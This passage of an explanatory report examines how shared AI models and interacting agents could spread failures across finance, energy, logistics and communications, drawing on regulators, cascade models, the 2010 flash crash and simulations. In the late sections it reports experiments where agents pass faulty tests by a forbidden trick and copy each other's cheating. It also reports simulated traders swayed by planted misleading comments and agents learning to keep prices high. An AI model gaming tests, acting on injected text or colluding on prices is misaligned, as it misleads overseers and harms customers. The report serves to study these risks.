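*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also measures agreement only in cases where both models are wrong, so two good models don't appear similar just because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that the remaining mistakes become more alike as models improve.

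Similar training is the likely reason different models share weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that developers often use overlapping collections of web text, similar designs and similar methods of refining a model's answers. Many developers also train smaller models to imitate larger ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the smaller models can inherit the larger ones' security weaknesses, so a market with many models may contain few independent ones.

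Still, models don't have to be so alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Developers could in principle offer customers a variety of models without losing accuracy, though current training methods don't seem to produce much variety.

In all of these tests, every model answered the same questions, which rarely happens across sectors. An agent that checks payments and one that assigns lorries to loading bays handle different tasks, so a shared weakness would normally cause scattered errors on different days. Both would fail at once only if something triggered the weakness in both places, such as a false news report, a new version of the model, or an attacker who sends the same misleading text to many companies. High error correlations therefore show that a second model is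 a weak safeguard, but they don't give the probability that two sectors will fail together.

### Why financial authorities are worried

Central banks and financial supervisors seem to have studied shared AI more closely than authorities in the other three sectors. Their arguments mostly concern finance, but several would apply to any companies that use the same software.

Cecchetti and colleagues group the sources of systemic risk into five categories: assets that are hard to sell when depositors want their money back, exposure to the same risk, connections between institutions, services that nobody can replace quickly, and debt. They judge that concentration among AI providers and the use of similar models each add to four of the five. They do not estimate the size of these effects.

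Supervisors use stress tests to calculate what would happen to banks in a crisis. Many of these tests rely on tables of how much each bank owes the others. The tables don't capture the risk of a faulty model or corrupt data update hitting many banks at once, because that kind of failure doesn't spread through loans.

Cecchetti and colleagues add that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A flaw discovered at one bank could therefore lead many others to drop the same model within days, including some that had suffered no harm. They would then all need replacements at once, and changing providers is expensive.

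They also write that the failure of an AI system governing the energy grid or a telecoms network could "quickly turn into a financial crisis" by paralysing payments and trading. This would be a one-way cascade, from the failed network to finance. The grid example depends on AI governing the grid, which it does not do at present.

By July 2026, the ESRB was more concerned about shared vulnerabilities. Its report describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, while the newest models could complete all of them.

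This matters for shared software because defenders have relied on having time. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. Attackers then used to need weeks to turn the published flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB reports that AI can now do it in hours. The fix itself can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can see what changed between the old and new versions of the program.

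A bank may break its own systems if it installs the repair at once, but it stays exposed while it tests the repair. The ESRB concludes that companies acting separately can't manage this risk, although it expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

The International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the main danger is the number of targets attackers can reach through common technology, more than any new type of attack. It distinguishes using the same technology from relying on the same provider. Two banks can run the same free software library on their own servers without sharing a supplier, so inspecting a cloud provider would not reduce the risk they share.

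Adrian and colleagues also note that the same infrastructure may support the rest of the economy, so an incident can pass between finance and other sectors. They recommend dividing networks into sections so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the others. This reduces the damage from a shared flaw without requiring every company to use different software.

### The case for sharing

Sharing also prevents failures. Adrian and colleagues write that common infrastructure makes systems more efficient and better able to work together. They also observe that financial institutions in poorer countries often rely on small suppliers for custom software, which can delay repairs and leave the institutions exposed to known flaws for longer. More people look for faults in a popular software library, and one correction fixes the problem for everyone who uses it.

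The number of separate repairs a failure requires matters as much as the number of users it affects. In October 2025, Amazon could correct its address records once for all its customers. If each customer had run its own database with the same fault, thousands of technical teams would have had to find and fix it. Providers can also limit the harm from updates by sending them to a small group of customers first.

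In the earlier example, suppose that moving to a well-run shared provider halves each sector's annual chance of failure, from 1% to 0.5%, and that the provider causes a fifth of the remaining failures. The four sectors would then have a total of two failures a century instead of four, but all four would fail together once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100 million. Each company would be right to move if it cared only about its own service, while a government might prefer four separate failures to one joint failure. The owners of Brummitt's linked networks faced a similar conflict.

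Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone uses the same algorithm for a certain kind of decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because its users all make the same errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the analogy with farming, where planting a single crop makes total failure more likely. They doubt that a single algorithm makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they find that concerns about people's agency count both for and against using one.

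Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, so it applies to shared errors of judgement, not outages. The farming comparison fits outages rather well, since a model that stops working does so for all its users.

Some companies spread their work among several shared providers. The payments company Form3 runs its services on more than one cloud at the same time, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). This protects against the loss of one cloud, but it costs more, and a fault in Form3's own software would still affect every copy.

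### What European and British regulators can do

The EU addresses this risk mainly through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The three EU supervisory authorities used these registers to identify the suppliers that finance depends on most, and they can examine how those suppliers manage risk. The EU named 19 such suppliers in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange among them.

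When Cecchetti and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the main AI developers were outside the reach of financial supervisors. This may soon change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision through DORA. This was expected but not yet decided.

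The ESRB warns that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, such as the volunteers who maintain a free library, and that some financial institutions don't have to keep a register. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) add in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

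Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses them, usually on the advice of regulators. In July 2026 it chose the first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says these suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The regulators can make and enforce rules for them. The regulators are still working out how to recover the cost of this oversight and will take comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*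 (2026).

A British parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November, the Treasury had designated the large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

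Both systems cover only finance. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* specifies that oversight applies to services for the financial sector and not to a provider's wider operations. If a bank and a freight company use the same cloud region, the financial regulators can ask how an outage would affect the bank, but they have no duty to find out whether it would also stop the freight company's lorries.

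The freight company may benefit anyway, because a provider that makes a region more reliable to satisfy bank regulators often makes it more reliable for other customers who use the same buildings and software. But a joint assessment across sectors is still missing. A supplier could fall just short of being critical to finance, energy, logistics or communications when each sector is assessed separately, even though its failure would disrupt all four.

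The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The ESRB sees it as a possible way to address some of these risks. But regulating models doesn't identify which companies depend on each one. To find out, regulators in the four sectors would have to combine registers like those DORA requires and trace each service back to the model, cloud region and libraries it runs on.

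## How AI agents could pass a disturbance from one sector to another

An electricity trader and a freight company can use AI agents that have nothing in common and still affect each other, because what one agent buys or reroutes changes the prices and workloads that the other responds to. Even a complete register of models and cloud regions would miss this risk of sectors failing together. Within finance, trading programs have already spread a disturbance by responding to each other in this way. In one simulation, language-model agents steadied a market when their information was right and disrupted it when their information was wrong. Nobody seems to have documented a case of AI agents carrying a disturbance from one sector into another.

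Suppose a forecast wrongly predicts a windless evening, with little wind power. The disturbance could travel as follows:

1. Agents at electricity traders buy power for that evening, and its price doubles.
2. An agent that runs refrigerated warehouses saves electricity by closing the loading bays for the evening and moving deliveries to the next day.
3. Agents at freight companies rearrange their lorries, so food reaches many shops late.
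4. An agent at a bank treats the late deliveries as a sign of trouble and lowers the shops' credit limits.
5. The shops order less, so the warehouses and freight companies lose business.

Nothing has broken, and each agent has done what its owner wanted. The disturbance can also die out at any step. For example, if the bank's agent waits a week before reacting to late deliveries, the shops keep their credit and order as usual.

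### How losses add up between sectors

The inoperability input-output model estimates the combined loss once such reactions have run their course. It builds on the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize for a method of calculating how a change in one part of an economy affects the rest. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted his method to infrastructure. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector fails to deliver, so 0 means business as usual and 1 means a complete stop. The model is

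x = Ax + c

Here c is the direct loss in each sector, x is the final loss in each sector, and A contains the share of each sector's loss that passes to each other sector. If energy passes 0.2 of its loss to logistics, a 10% loss in energy causes a 2% loss in logistics.

Now suppose that finance, energy, logistics and communications each pass a share a to each of the other three, that a is 0.2, and that energy loses 10% of its output. The other three sectors lose 2% each, or 6 percentage points together. Each of them passes on a fifth of its loss in three directions, which adds 3.6 points, and the next round adds about 2.2. Every round is 3a times as large as the one before, so the rounds add up to

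total loss = initial loss × 1 / (1 − 3a)

| Share passed to each other sector (a) | Total loss compared with the initial loss | Final loss in energy | Final loss in each other sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 times | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 31% | 23% |

In the last row, each link passes on less than a third of a loss, but energy's final loss is three times its initial loss because part of the damage keeps coming back to it. If losses could travel only from energy to communications, then to finance and then to logistics, the total loss at a = 0.3 would be 1.4 times the initial loss.

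Many weak links can amplify a loss as much as a few stronger ones. If each of ten sectors passes only 0.1 of its loss to each of the other nine, the total loss is also ten times the initial loss. An analyst who checked the links one at a time would find nothing alarming, because each link is weak.

Slightly strengthening every link adds most to the total loss when the links are already strong. Raising a from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the total from 1.2 to 1.4 times the initial loss, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.3 increases it from 4 to 10 times. Agents that react more readily to one another would therefore be a much larger problem in tightly connected sectors than in loosely connected ones.

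The links between real sectors are probably weak. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, gives link strengths, based partly on an Italian study, for outages of six to twelve hours in a fictitious country with 13 sectors. Among electricity, communications, finance and land transport, the strongest links are 0.1, from electricity to finance and from communications to finance. The links in the opposite direction are 0.005 each. The twelve links between these four sectors average about 0.026, and if all of them had that strength, the total loss would be only 1.08 times the initial loss. The scale behind these values counts even a complete stop as 0.5, so it may understate the strongest links.

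Knock-on losses also arrive late. In Sellevåg's simulation of a twelve-hour power failure, sectors other than electricity account for about 5% of the combined loss during those twelve hours, but 37% by the time all sectors have recovered. The delay depends partly on his assumption that every sector takes seven days to recover.

### Where the linear model fails

Doubling the initial loss always doubles the final loss in this model. If energy lost 50% of its output instead of 10%, the last row of the table would give it a final loss of 154%, which is impossible. The model also has no thresholds, so it cannot reproduce the sudden collapse of Buldyrev's networks or the disconnection of Italy's generators at 47.5 Hz. Haimes and Jiang present the linear form as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

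The shares in A are fixed, but real links between sectors change during a failure. Conte (2013), in *Time‐Varying Input‐Output Inoperability Model*, expects sectors to affect each other more strongly the longer an outage lasts. For example, a phone mast with a charged battery keeps working for the first hour of a power cut but stops once the battery is empty.

Researchers often estimate how much one industry depends on another from national accounts, which record what industries buy from one another. A bank spends little on electricity but cannot work without it, so its electricity bills understate its dependence. In *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model*, Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna (2009) propose replacing the financial data with the judgement of people who run the infrastructure.

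When the model uses national accounts, it also treats lost supply as a drop in demand, so losses pass from customers to their suppliers. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) uses it this way to estimate what power outages cost upstream industries. This method counts a coal mine's lost sales to a power station, but not the losses of a bakery that cannot run its ovens. It also leaves out gains, such as those of a lorry firm that takes over freight when the trains stop.

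The model is still useful for comparing responses. *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems* (Jiang and Haimes, 2004) finds that choosing where the initial loss falls can greatly reduce the losses that follow in other sectors. In Texas in 2021, this would have meant keeping the power on for gas producers.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes. This "flash crash" is a well-documented case of automated systems amplifying a disturbance by reacting to one another. The programs followed fixed trading rules and were not AI agents in the present sense.

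Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the findings of the two American market regulators. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, names the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The crash then developed in stages:

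1. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, and later sold aggressively as the price fell.
2. Trading volume rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Since the program's sales were tied to volume, heavier trading allowed it to sell faster.
3. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
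4. Buyers became scarce. By 2:45 pm, the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 pm.

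Speed made a large difference. The flash crash sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, according to the official summary reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last available contracts at each price before slower traders could.

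Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short trading pauses more often, each followed by an orderly reopening in which buyers and sellers submit their orders together. American exchanges tried out such circuit breakers across the industry after the crash. A pause gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense and to place orders to buy. It also has to cover every connected market, since the five-second pause in futures did not stop individual shares from falling.

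The crash stayed within finance largely because it was so short. Freight companies and power station operators do not change their plans over half an hour of strange share prices. Kirilenko and colleagues think that such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risks. A crash's short duration would protect other sectors less if companies in those sectors used agents that acted on market prices within minutes. If an agent cancelled an order from a supplier because the supplier's shares had fallen 60% in a crash like this, the delivery would still be missing after the price recovered.

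A circuit breaker is also harder to build outside finance. An exchange can pause electricity trading for five minutes, but the grid still has to match supply and demand during the pause.

### Language-model agents in a simulated market

*Agentic Trading* (2026) notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of language-model agents affect markets, and calls for simulations before companies deploy them. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran one such simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, with a single asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with agents that all ran on one model from Anthropic or Google.

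The agents traded using a noisy estimate of the true value, and the more agents there were, the closer the market price stayed to that value. With no random traders left, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The models that placed bigger orders in response to a gap were best at closing it.

In a second test, every agent also received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. Each additional agent now made the price less accurate. A market made up only of agents had an average price error five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Depending on the model, only 42 to 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed and harmless.

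The agents' readiness to act on a signal thus steadied the market in one test and destabilised it in the other. But the second test was harsh. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how well they follow instructions. Every agent read the same comments throughout, whereas real traders use different sources and can stop trusting one that keeps being wrong. The agents also had no other assets to trade, and the market had no rules to halt trading.

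Ross and colleagues also asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what remained. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining answers were. Having the same developer had no significant effect on similarity, although earlier tests with shared questions had found more agreement between models from one developer. This finding is tentative because there were only 21 pairs of models.

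### Scenarios for electricity markets

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a smart grid, in which homes, small generators and large companies trade electricity through software. The paper describes how trouble might develop, but doesn't simulate it or measure how likely it is.

Darius and colleagues describe a herding scenario in which a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, other agents that follow trends buy too, and trade news reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price stops reflecting the cost of generation until a shock, such as a power station failing, sends it down again. They do not expect mature agents to keep following prices blindly, but argue that even a short phase of imitation could do damage. They also cite research that found people herding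 in energy markets during crises, so the danger exists without AI too.

In another scenario, one company's agent raises its price a little, a competitor's agent finds it profitable to follow, and both learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Darius and colleagues cite some experimental support for this from a simulation of competing charging stations for electric cars, in which learning agents scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of such collusion. These high prices would pass a steady cost to other sectors rather than cause a sudden failure.

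The third scenario mixes agents that follow price trends, agents that trade against those trends and agents that mislead the others. The agents that trade against trends sell when prices are far above the cost of generation and buy after a crash, which counteracts the trend followers. A market with enough of these agents might be less volatile than one without AI, but the scenarios can't show how many it would need.

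A swing in the electricity price would have to change something physical before it reached another sector. A factory with a fixed-price contract might not be affected for months, while a refrigerated warehouse that buys power by the hour could respond the same evening.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also copy each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass the test was a trick that the instructions forbade.

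Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

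The planted cheat can't have caused all of this. Its six neighbours make up only about 3% of the ordinary agents, so much of the cheating in that first round probably started elsewhere. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly and none cheat.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common. The experiment was too small to establish that the type of network caused this difference, but the result resembles that for the coupled lattices, where long links spread damage further.

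These results show that a habit can spread among agents that read one another's work, but not that a disturbance can cross between sectors. Every task was a programming problem, and the agents in the networks worked on the same one. An agent at a bank and an agent at a port would normally have no shared record to copy from. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether agents cheat also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, even when it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

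### How agents could absorb a disturbance

Much of the same evidence also suggests that agents sharing information can spread corrections as well as mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, and a company would want the same from an agent that finds a broken sensor or a false price. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in Vaid's networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

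Agents can also find substitutes faster than people. If a port closes, an agent can compare hundreds of other routes within minutes and book the remaining space before the cargo spoils. In the input-output model, such an agent lowers the share of a loss that logistics passes on. If agents cut every share from 0.2 to 0.1, the total loss would fall from 2.5 times the initial loss to 1.4 times.

If agents instead raised the shares by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect would be far larger, and the total would rise to 10 times the initial loss. When links are already strong, a small chance of amplification can therefore outweigh a larger chance of absorption. When links are as weak as in Sellevåg's example, neither amplification nor absorption makes much difference.

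Ross and colleagues' first test is direct evidence that agents can steady a market. Automated traders also steadied the market at the start of the 2010 flash crash by buying many of the contracts on sale, but they stopped absorbing the sales once they wanted to sell too. The simulated control centre of the Polish grid prevented more failures than its links caused. In each case the help depended on accurate information or spare capacity.

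### Speed, similarity and limits on authority

Whether agents absorb or amplify a disturbance depends partly on how fast they react compared with the people who could correct them. At a = 0.3, the input-output model takes 21 rounds of reactions to reach 90% of the total loss. Those rounds take about five months if companies adjust their orders weekly, which gives managers time to find other suppliers, but only 21 minutes if agents adjust the orders every minute.

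Supervision after the event is too slow at that speed. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an autonomous system's actions afterwards no longer works as a way to manage risk. The flash crash lasted 36 minutes, and the regulators published their report on it almost five months later.

AI agents can overload a shared system by all making the same sensible decision. Suppose 100 cold stores each need an extra 1 MW for cooling for an hour in the evening, and the local grid can supply an extra 40 MW in any hour. If the agents running the stores all pick the cheapest hour, they will need 100 MW at once and overload the grid, whereas spreading the demand evenly over four hours would take only 25 MW in each. Agents might pick the same hour because they share a model, but agents built on different models could do so too if they all see the same price. The grid company could reduce the risk by offering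 different customers different cheap hours.

Limits on what agents can do without approval can take effect as quickly as the agents act. A company might let an agent change at most 5% of the company's orders in an hour, with a person approving anything larger. But the limit has to apply to the right quantity. The program that started the flash crash had a limit on its share of trading volume but none on price or time, so it could trade more as volume rose, just as the market became dangerous.

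Agents need such limits more than older trading programs did because their owners specify less. Reed and colleagues point out that the user sets an agent's goal, while the agent chooses how to reach it and may bring in other AI systems to help. A company that has approved the goal of cutting electricity costs may not have considered that the agent might close the loading bays.

Limits can also block useful actions. An agent that may change only 5% of its orders cannot reroute all the cargo from a closed port. Companies could set looser limits for actions that relieve a shortage, such as using less electricity when it is scarce, than for actions that worsen it. This works only if the agent can tell which actions would help, which is hard when the information about the shortage is false.

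### Whether it has already happened

The evidence for this route comes from simulations, scenarios, programming experiments and a market crash that did not involve AI agents. Thapa and colleagues define the risk of a cascade between infrastructure systems as a possibility, and their grid example is hypothetical. They also warn that shared data and synchronised automation can create paths between systems that a map of physical links would not show.

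The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because counts of interrupted services don't include disturbances that travel through prices. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the flash crash because the exchange's records showed the time of each trade to the second, the order of the trades, and the accounts on both sides.

An investigator would need comparable records from three sectors to follow a disturbance from an electricity price to a late lorry and then to a shop's credit limit. Those records would show the order of events but not what caused them. Reed and colleagues note that a language model's explanation of its own decision can be plausible without being true. A better test would be to rerun the agent many times with and without the suspected signal and compare how often it lowers the credit limit. Companies would need to keep a copy of what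 each agent was shown and the exact version of the model it ran on.
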